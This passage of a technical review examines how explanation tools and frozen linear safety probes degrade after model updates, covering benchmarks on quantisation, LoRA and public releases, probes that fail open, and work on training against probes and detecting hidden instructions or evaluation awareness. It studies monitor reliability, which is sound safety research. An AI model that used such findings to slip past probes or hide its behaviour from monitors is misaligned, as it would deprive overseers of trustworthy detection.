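| Correct for the new model | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Frozen estimator | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Frozen estimator, corrected to the new total | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11 |

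The last row shows the scores after FastSHAP's optional correction, which removes any gap between their sum and the current model's total. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step never moves the scores further from the true values. Here it reduces the distance from 5 to 4.95, but the wrong feature still ranks first. At the input (1, 1), both models output 3, so there is no gap to correct.

KernelSHAP evaluates the model again for every explanation, so it would compute new scores from the outputs the model now gives, 3 for x₁ alone and 8 for x₂ alone. If it queried a frozen surrogate to save time, its scores would not reflect these new outputs.

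Training a new estimator after each update takes more time at first but can save time overall. In Jethani and colleagues' image experiments, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 146 minutes on Imagenette, a set of larger ones. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,090 minutes to explain 1,000 Imagenette images. At these speeds, retraining FastSHAP takes less time than using KernelSHAP once an operator needs more than about 1,500 explanations for CIFAR-10 or 130 for Imagenette.

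A frozen estimator's error after a shift depends on how far the correct scores move. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in small networks that predict life expectancy, loan acceptance and income. They retrained the networks on noisier data or, for life expectancy, on data that included later years. Their motivating example is an applicant whom a bank rejects for low income. The applicant earns more and reapplies, but the bank's updated model now relies mainly on credit score.

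They find that standard training gives low explanation stability, even between networks of similar accuracy. Their analysis bounds the change in a network's weights by

√(L · D / γ) + C,

where D is the distance between the old and new datasets, L measures the network's sensitivity to its inputs, γ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and C is a small constant. A second bound limits the average change in the network's input gradients, a simple kind of attribution score, in proportion to the change in weights. Quadrupling γ therefore halves the main term. Meyer and colleagues offer the bounds as a guide to which training choices help, since they are too loose to predict actual changes.

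These experiments recomputed each explanation on the new network, so a changed explanation could be perfectly faithful. For a frozen estimator, stability would be a fault, because its scores would stay the same while the correct scores changed. If the correct scores move by a distance m and the estimator's error on the old model was e, its error on the new model is at least m − e. In the example above, the correct scores move by 5, so an estimator that was off by 1 on the old model is off by at least 4 on the new one.

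### What "generalizes" means in the accuracy tests

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on census records, bank marketing, company bankruptcies and online news. On three of these datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached in one pass. But they split each dataset at random into training, validation and test data, so the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

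*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method. It computes a noisy, low-compute estimate of the scores for each training input, then trains a network to predict these estimates. If the errors average to zero, the network can learn the correct scores even though the individual targets are inaccurate. On Imagenette, the predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the targets used roughly a tenth as many.

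Covert and colleagues report that their models generalize well to unseen examples. These examples come from the same datasets as the training data, such as held-out Imagenette images, so the result supports using the estimator on more data from those datasets. It does not show how well the estimator would work on photographs from another source.

Their analysis also shows that random noise in the targets mainly slows training, while a systematic error makes the network learn the wrong function. Scores saved from an old model have a systematic error with respect to the new one, so an estimator trained on them would converge to the old model's importances no matter how many scores it was trained on.

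### FastSHAP and a transfer test on text

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) tried to extend learned estimators to BERT, an early transformer language model. They first found that KernelSHAP, the usual slow method, was unreliable. When they ran it twice on restaurant reviews with 200 samples and different random seeds, the two rankings of the words had an average correlation of only 0.16.

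The reference scores come from a more compute-intensive method that averages over 25 random orderings of the words. These scores also served as training data for the paper's own estimator. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the reference scores on restaurant reviews (Yelp) and on sentence pairs that a model must judge for logical consistency (MNLI).

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
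| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Yang and colleagues' estimator | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| The reference with another random seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

FastSHAP and the BERT classifier had to fit in the same processor's memory, so Yang and colleagues could train FastSHAP on only one text at a time, with 32 masked versions of each. Training was unstable and took three days on one processor. The poor result may reflect noisy training under the memory limit more than a flaw in the objective, and more computing resources might change it.

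On Yelp, FastSHAP's mean squared error was less than half that of KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, yet it ranked the words much less accurately. An operator who monitored only squared error would therefore prefer the method that ranks words worse.

Yang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of a learned estimator on a different source of text. They trained both the classifier and the estimator on Yelp, then explained the classifier's predictions on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The estimator's correlation with the reference was about 0.50 on SST-2, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46 on SST-2. The estimator kept much of its accuracy, but both tasks involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and many of the same words matter in each. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data without verification.

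They also used the scores to help adapt an MNLI classifier to another dataset. Accuracy was 68.0% with their estimator's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% when every word had the same score, so this experiment is weak evidence that the scores transfer.

### Selectors that encode the prediction

Some learned explainers, such as L2X and INVASE, select a small set of important features instead of scoring every feature. They train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks features, and a predictor predicts the target from those features alone. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features seem to contain the information that matters.

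Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the selector can pass the label to the predictor through its choice of features. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while revealing a single pixel per image, too little to identify a digit from brightness alone. The selector recognizes the digit itself and encodes it in the pixel's position, for example by revealing one particular pixel for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor learns this code during training and doesn't need the pixel's value. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for labels that depend only on the input, selecting at most one feature is optimal whenever the method penalizes larger selections and the input has at least as many features as there are classes.

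EVAL-X, an independent evaluator, is a predictor trained on images with random pixels hidden. It is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code in which the choice of pixels itself signals the label. REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains its own predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to choose features that this predictor can use.

| Method | MNIST accuracy with its own predictor | MNIST accuracy under EVAL-X |
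|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X and REAL-X share a training method, which may favour REAL-X, but a separate test on chest X-rays is consistent with the ranking. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 images. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57.

Joint training can also lead the selector to omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts an emergency patient's survival. The selector can pass only the relevant image to the predictor, which can infer the blood result from which image it receives. On artificial data with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs.

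This leakage happens without distribution shift, but it makes later checks for shift unreliable. If the selector encodes its own classification, a drop in the pair's accuracy on new images shows that the selector classifies them badly, and steady accuracy does not show that its explanations are faithful.

A milder form of the problem affects methods that score features for one chosen class, including LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 55% chance of a patient returning to hospital. The patient's notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies" because it counts against the chosen class, the remaining words might suggest an 80% chance. Jethani and colleagues propose choosing features that keep the model's probabilities for all classes close to those for the full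 input.

### Local surrogates and inputs that never occur

LIME and KernelSHAP explain one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Both choose an intercept a₀ and scores a_i to minimize

Σ_S π(S) [f(x_S) − a₀ − Σ_{i∈S} a_i]²,

where x_S is a copy that keeps only the features in S and π(S) is its weight. LIME may add a penalty that favours simpler explanations, and KernelSHAP uses the weights that produce Shapley values. Both methods have to put something in place of the hidden features, and the resulting combinations may never occur in real data.

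Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, and compare two models, f = 2x₁ + x₂ and g = 2x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁(x₁ − x₂). The extra term in g is zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so the models make identical predictions on real inputs. At (1, 1), with hidden features set to zero, f gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1. The scores for g are 7 and −4, because g outputs 12 at the artificial input (1, 0). These scores are correct for g as a formula but misleading about how it treats real inputs.

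*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses several statistical distances to measure how far altered sequences are from the originals. Conventional masking moved the sequences further from the original data than the paper's own method did.

A local surrogate is therefore exposed to distribution shift at the moment of fitting, even when the input and the model are both familiar.

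### Surrogates reused on another population

A global surrogate replaces these separate fits with one explanation of the whole model. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, show how it can fail when the input distribution shifts. Suppose the model's decision depends only on whether x₂ is positive, but the surrogate checks x₁ instead. If the two features are always equal, the surrogate has perfect fidelity. If they become independent and each is positive half the time, it agrees with the model on only half of the inputs.

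They then tested surrogates of a five-layer neural network on real data about bail, school graduation and diabetes. They fitted each surrogate on people from one state, school district or county and applied it to people from another. One of the surrogate methods, MUSE, produces a set of if-then rules. For LIME and SHAP, they kept a few local models and used the nearest one for each new person.

Their own method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate with the lowest error under the worst shift in an allowed set:

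minimize over E: average over x of max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)),

where B is the complex model, E the surrogate and δ a limited change concentrated in a few features. Changing x₁ alone would immediately expose the false rule in the example. The table gives fidelity on the original group, then on the new one.

| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, reused | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
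| SHAP, reused | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasize the percentage drop in fidelity, which is 12% to 23% for the older methods and at most 7% for ROPE. ROPE's single logistic regression loses only 3% on the bail data but still ends up less faithful than the reused LIME models, because it started much lower. The ROPE version with several rule sets has both a small drop and the highest fidelity on every new group.

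The LIME and SHAP figures come from reusing old local models. Both methods normally fit a new model for each person, and this experiment doesn't measure how faithful those new models would be.

### Models trained to describe activations

A newer kind of learned explainer answers questions in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of a language model to take another model's activations and a question about them, such as whether the input text was positive. The training tasks cover hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification and predicting the words before or after the activations.

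To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If an update only makes the model's activations longer, the oracle receives the same input as before. If the update changes their directions, the oracle receives a different vector of the usual length and still produces a fluent answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from an original chat model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%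 for the best earlier method of that kind.

These results are impressive because the oracle was trained on neither the tasks nor the fine-tuned models. More varied training data also helped: ten of twelve combinations of model and task did best with the full mixture. But the oracle is still far from dependable, since it gives the wrong word in about four cases out of five. The tests also change the task and the model together, so measuring how much the model shift alone reduces accuracy would require a second oracle trained on the fine-tuned copies. This comparison is practical for small models, since training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end processor.

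*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) already relies on this kind of transfer, using an oracle to ask whether a fine-tuned model believes it is being tested or is in real use. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because the oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Averaging corrects for option order but not for errors caused by fine-tuning's changes to the activations.

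### Which shifts researchers have measured

| Tool | New inputs, same model | Frozen tool, changed model |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP and Stochastic Amortization | Only held-out data from the same source | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues' estimator | Restaurant reviews to film reviews | Not measured |
| L2X, INVASE and REAL-X | Only held-out data from the same source | Not measured |
| Reused LIME and SHAP models, MUSE and ROPE | One region to another | Not measured |
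| Activation oracles | Not separated from the change of model | Fine-tuned copies, with new tasks |

For attribution estimators, the case against reusing a frozen tool after a model update therefore rests on the mathematics and on Meyer and colleagues' evidence that correct scores change. To test this directly, researchers could simply fine-tune a classifier, then compare scores from its old estimator and a newly trained one with the slow method's scores on a few hundred inputs. Operators could use the same comparison as a spot check. On text, they would first have to run the slow method twice to measure how much its scores vary between runs.

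## Experiments that update the model under a frozen probe

Duan tested probes by keeping the prompts, labels and probe the same and changing only the model, so any difference in AUROC comes from the model shift. No one has yet run this test on attribution estimators.

Duan's updates are of four kinds. *Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, only 16 of them if a weight gets 4 bits. *LoRA*, a low-cost form of fine-tuning, keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter. In the notation of *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), a layer that turned an input X into WX now outputs

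WX + αBAX,

where A and B are thin matrices and α scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Merged LoRA* adds the finished correction to the weights and stores W + αBA as a single matrix. *QLoRA* trains an adapter on top of a model that is already in 4-bit form.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for four tasks:

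- **Harmfulness:** harmful against harmless prompts.
- **Privacy:** text with personal information against text without it.
- **Refusal-compliance:** unsafe requests against safe ones that sound alarming, from a public set of 450 prompts called XSTest.
- **High stakes:** artificial prompts on the same topics with high or low stakes.

Each task has up to 1,000 prompts, with 30% held out for testing. At each of six layers, Duan trained five probes on different random samples of the training prompts.

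The twelve updates are five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information), merged versions of those three adapters, and one QLoRA adapter for safety. The design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 *cells*, each one combination of model, task, update, layer and probe. Duan completed only 2,520 of them because three kinds of quantisation had no public Gemma version.

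Before the full run, Duan defined a *big drop* as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC and an *operational failure* as an AUROC below 0.70. Only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model were eligible, and all the completed cells met that condition.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
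| Quantisation, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

INT8 stores weights in 8 bits and NF4 stores them in 4. GPTQ and AWQ use sample data to limit the rounding error. W8A8 rounds the activations as well as the weights.

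Fine-tuning accounts for 752 of the 768 big drops and all 231 operational failures. With any cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, quantisation produces big drops in less than 7% of cells, while every kind of fine-tuning produces them in more than 35%.

The cells provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The five probes at a layer share most of their training prompts and all of their test prompts, and the merged LoRA cells nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. Duan's confidence intervals assume that the cells are independent, so they are too narrow. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but the smaller gap between LoRA and QLoRA may not be.

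### Why quantisation does so little damage

Quantisation changes a model's activations. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier identified from the activations whether a model had 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights. It was almost always right from the first quantised layer onwards and still more than 80% accurate in the last third of the network. The text the models wrote did not indicate their precision.

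Quantisation causes small changes in a model's activation space compared with instruction tuning. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared the distances between prompts in that space before and after an update, and defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Across 16 models, 8-bit quantisation caused a drift of 0.7% and 4-bit quantisation 3.6%. Drift between 23 base models and their instruction-tuned versions averaged 25%.

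A small rotation barely lowers a good probe's AUROC. In the earlier model of two round Gaussian clouds, the 15° rotation that Varshney measured after 4-bit quantisation would lower an AUROC of 0.983 by 0.003, which is close to the median losses in Duan's quantised models. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, which often preserves the activations that a probe reads, while fine-tuning is not designed to do this.

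Frozen probes may be less robust to quantisation on smaller models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) froze XSTest probes on two sizes of Qwen2.5. NF4 quantisation lowered the average AUROC by 0.002 on the 7B model and by 0.036 on the 3B model, though most of the 3B loss came from one of the six layers.

### Which probes fail

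Some of Duan's probes failed far more often than others. The table covers all twelve updates.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
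| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of these cells are quantised models, on which probes rarely fail, so the rates understate the risk from fine-tuning. Quantisation caused only 16 big drops in total, which means the rate of big drops after fine-tuning alone must be at least 82% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal-compliance. About 43% of the privacy probes became operational failures.

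Part of the spread arises because the probes started with different AUROCs, and the same rotation lowers a weaker probe's AUROC more. In the round-cloud model, the median losses in the table correspond to rotations of about 47° for privacy and 23° for refusal-compliance. The privacy probe still seems more fragile, but its rotation is only about twice as large, while its rate of big drops is seven times as high.

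Recall can drop substantially even when AUROC barely changes, as the recall column shows. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC but caught 12 percentage points fewer of the high-stakes prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. These recall figures are noisy because a test set with about 150 negative prompts allows only one false positive at that rate.

Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which the model may represent in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Another possible explanation is that some of the updates retrained the model's handling of personal information. That can't be the main reason, because in a smaller test with one privacy update and two safety updates, the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under all three. The update's topic did matter for the harmfulness probes, which lost only 0.017 under the privacy update and did worse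 under the safety updates.

Duan also argues that a monitor can still work after the behaviour it tracks is retrained, because the refusal-compliance probe remained stable under safety training. But the XSTest labels record whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. A probe for refusal itself might do worse. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction associated with refusal drifted during instruction tuning in all three models it studied.

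### Drift or erasure

To test whether the information had moved within the activations (drift) or disappeared from them (erasure), Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if the old probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.898. So in most of these cells, the activations still separated the two classes almost as well as before.

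Three further checks rule out other explanations for the failures:

- **Serving method.** Merged and unmerged adapters compute the same function apart from rounding. Of 720 matched pairs of cells, only three had a big drop with one version and not the other. The change in the weights therefore causes the damage, not the way the adapter runs.
- **Chance in training.** Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds. The median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between seeds, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the result. That range is still almost half of a big drop, so one adapter gives only a rough estimate of the damage.
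- **Token position.** The main probes read the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells, Duan also tested probes that read the model's response, and these lost more, 0.082 of AUROC compared with 0.030.

In the retraining test, a new probe can succeed even if the old representation is gone. The new probe is trained on the labels, so it may find a different cue that predicts them, such as particular words in the prompt. Its success shows only that the information is available.

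Realignment gives better evidence for drift, because fitting a map without labels cannot find a new cue. Duan's unlabelled maps repaired the stale probes, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), such a map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases of continued training. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the drift there, and full recovery also required stretching or shearing them in about 16 to 64 dimensions. The cosine rule for rotated probes therefore describes only part of what fine-tuning does.

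But drift is not guaranteed. The same paper describes a training objective that rewards a model for making its internal state resemble a reconstruction of that state. Training with this objective erased information that a probe could previously decode, while the model's perplexity stayed the same. Training a model against a fixed probe can also shift its representations away from that probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), activations crossed the probe's boundary but the harmful behaviour remained.

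### Is QLoRA worse than LoRA?

Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update in the benchmark and attributes this to training on a quantised model. But the QLoRA figures come from a single safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters with different purposes. If safety training does more damage than the three kinds of training do on average, QLoRA would look worse even if quantisation made no difference. A fair comparison would use the same training data for both methods.

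Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples, half of them ordinary answers to safe requests and half short refusals of harmful ones. The table gives the change in AUROC for standard probes, averaged over six layers, three random splits of the XSTest prompts and three training seeds.

| Model | Training examples | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 256 | −0.097 | −0.093 |
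| Qwen2.5 3B | 512 | −0.080 | −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | −0.081 | −0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 512 | −0.051 | −0.058 |

QLoRA causes a smaller loss than LoRA in two of the four comparisons and a slightly larger one in the other two. On the 7B model, which Duan also used, QLoRA's average losses fall on both sides of the big-drop limit. These comparisons show no sign that training on a quantised model consistently increases the loss.

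In another respect, these results are worse than Duan's. Duan's XSTest probe was the most stable of the four, with big drops in at most 12% of fine-tuned cells, but Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 0.05 to 0.08 on the same 7B model at the same six layers. A few badly damaged layers affect an average more than a median or a failure rate. This probably explains only part of the difference, since none of Duan's refusal-compliance probes fell below 0.70. The adapters must also have differed in their effects, and possible reasons include the amount of training, the training data and the model.

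#### Amount of training

Duan doesn't report how many examples the adapters were trained on, so the amounts of training can't be compared directly. Bakker and Louizos made one pass through the data, updating the weights once every eight examples. Training on their smaller set therefore took only 32 steps, but it lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Doubling the data made the drop larger with QLoRA and smaller with LoRA.

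Most of the drift may happen early in training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that the refusal direction moved most in the first stages of tuning, for example within one pass through the data. Drift also depends on the size of the change to the weights. When Raju added LoRA-style perturbations to models, drift grew with the rank and scale of the perturbations.

But heavy training doesn't always make a probe stale. Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from a stronger reasoning model. On XSTest, the AUROC fell by at most 0.011, much less than after the 32 steps. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and chose the layer that best separated the classes, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos read only the last token at fixed layers. Averaging may cancel some of the changes at individual tokens, but nobody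 has tested this on the same adapters.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly at later stages of pretraining. How well the probes held up depended on their design. One kind, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model. With another kind, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

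#### Training data and model

The training data could affect a probe in at least two ways. First, fine-tuning on refusals could change how the model represents harmful requests, which is what an XSTest probe reads. This fits the larger losses of Duan's harmfulness probes under safety updates. Second, the form of the answers may matter. Bakker and Louizos trained the model to answer every harmful request with one of five short refusals. The model starts to produce the refusal at the last token of the prompt, where their probe reads, so even a little training on these uniform answers could change the activations there.

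How well a frozen probe transfers also depends on the property it detects. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truth probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B classified statements about cities with 95.8% accuracy when applied to the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the tuned version.

The 3B Qwen model lost more than the 7B model in every comparison that used the same method and data. Larger models may be more robust, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

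### Limits of the tests

Duan's models have 2 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest deployed systems, and all the fine-tuned versions use rank-16 adapters. The benchmark does not cover reinforcement learning or full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that activations in the available reinforcement-learning versions of the base models were almost the same as in the base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998. The quantisation results may therefore be a better guide to the effects of such updates than the LoRA results.

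The four tasks are stand-ins for what an operator would want to detect. The high-stakes prompts come from templates, and the harmfulness and refusal-compliance labels describe the request, not what the model does in response. The prompts are also single-turn, so an attack spread over a conversation or hidden in a long document could depend on activations that these tests don't cover.

Duan doesn't report error rates at a frozen threshold, which matter most for a deployed probe. If quantisation raised every score by the same amount, false alarms could multiply without changing Duan's AUROC or recall figures.

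## Measurements on public model releases

Duan's adapters show what a known and fairly small change does to a probe. Developers use far more data and several kinds of training to turn a base model into an assistant, and they later replace the assistant with new versions. Running a frozen probe on the public checkpoints from before and after such an update measures the effect of changes that users receive.

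However, a release can change the chat template or settings, such as how the model encodes token positions, as well as the weights. If the probe fails, the comparison alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

Each release is also the product of a single training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model several times with different random seeds and compared which latents of a sparse dictionary were active together. The distance between two fine-tuned copies was more than half the distance from either copy to the original. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the original behaves like one more run, k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), so four reruns give 0.2 at best. Developers rarely publish reruns, so a claim that some kind of training harms probes needs support from several model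 families. An operator who only wants to know whether one release broke one probe can still measure that directly.

### A frozen 1% threshold on 16 updates

Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts on the older model of each pair. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and chose the layer and regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights) with the best AUROC on held-out prompts. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a set of benign prompts reached it, then applied the probes to the newer model with the same layer and threshold.

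The first phase covers seven updates. Six turn a base model into its instruction-tuned version, and the seventh replaces the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the seven were tested on a second dataset, which makes nine cells. The second phase adds nine updates, with one cell each. Four are new versions of instruction-tuned models, and five are steps between published stages of training. Shire and Kim fixed the rule for choosing these nine updates before they had any scores for them.

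Eight of the nine cells in the first phase fail closed, meaning the false-positive rate at least doubles. In the second phase, two fail closed and one fails open. The table shows half of the 18 cells. The first four rows use the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the others use WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
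| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
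| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rises from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is 17.4 because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. The AUROC in that cell falls by 0.0058, the largest change in any cell. None of the 18 probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

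The probe catches more harmful prompts in all ten cells that fail closed, so the only damage there is extra false alarms. The update from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 is more dangerous because detection falls from 73.8% to 36.5%, while false alarms almost disappear. An operator who tracked only complaints about blocked prompts would think the guardrail had improved.

#### How firm the counts are

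A threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts depends on about ten of the highest scores, so its false-positive rate varies between samples even when the model doesn't change. In four of the ten cells that fail closed, the range across the random splits includes a ratio below 2. Shire and Kim also compared how far the older and newer models miss the target on the same splits. Of the seven updates tested on Aegis, the newer model clearly missed by more in only two at a 1% target, but in six at a 5% target, where the threshold is less noisy. The count of eight in nine therefore depends on averages, some of which are close to the limit.

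At a 5% target, five of the 18 cells fail closed and the same Mistral update fails open. Another five cells failed closed at the 1% target but not at 5%, and their ratios fell from between 2.1 and 3.2 to between 1.6 and 1.8. A looser threshold therefore makes the failures smaller but doesn't prevent them.

The average false-positive rate can also hide a large increase on one kind of prompt. For Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix barely changed, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound alarming. After Mistral's base-to-instruct update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48.0% of these safe prompts, up from 5.3%.

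Neither a change of processor nor the linear form of the probe explains the failures. Some of the older and newer models may have run on different processors, but moving an unchanged Mistral model from one type of processor to another changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed closed in seven of the nine cells in the first phase.

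#### What caused the failures

The two phases differ in prompt format and data as well as in the kind of update. In the first, Shire and Kim gave both models the prompt as plain text, so the instruction-tuned models ran outside their normal chat format. In the second, they used the instruction-tuned models' own chat templates. The lower failure rate in the second phase may come from the smaller updates, the templates or the different data.

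Three updates in the second phase also changed the text around the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, adds a default system message. Two of these three are the updates that fail closed. When Shire and Kim read only the last token instead of the average across tokens, the Llama update failed open instead of closed, the OLMo 2 update no longer failed, and a Qwen update that had been within the limits failed open. The direction of failure therefore depends on more than the update. Shire and Kim also chose a new layer and regularisation strength for this test, so the change in tokens may not be the only cause of the different results.

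The template can't have caused the failure in Mistral 7B Instruct, because the text stayed the same. The update also changed two settings, how token positions are encoded and how far back the model can attend. The base versions differ in the same two settings, yet the false-positive rate hardly changed between them (a ratio of 1.01). This suggests that the weights are the main cause, although the base models were tested on different data.

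### Most of the change comes from two numbers

The earlier mathematics explains how a threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim tested how much of the real change in false alarms follows from the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores alone. Their two-moment model converts each old score to

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the update, and counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold.

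Suppose the threshold is −0.5, and an update changes the mean from −4 to −3.4 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.8. A benign prompt that used to score −1.5 now scores −3.4 + 2.5 × 1.2 = −0.4 and triggers a false alarm. If only the mean had changed, it would score −0.9 and pass.

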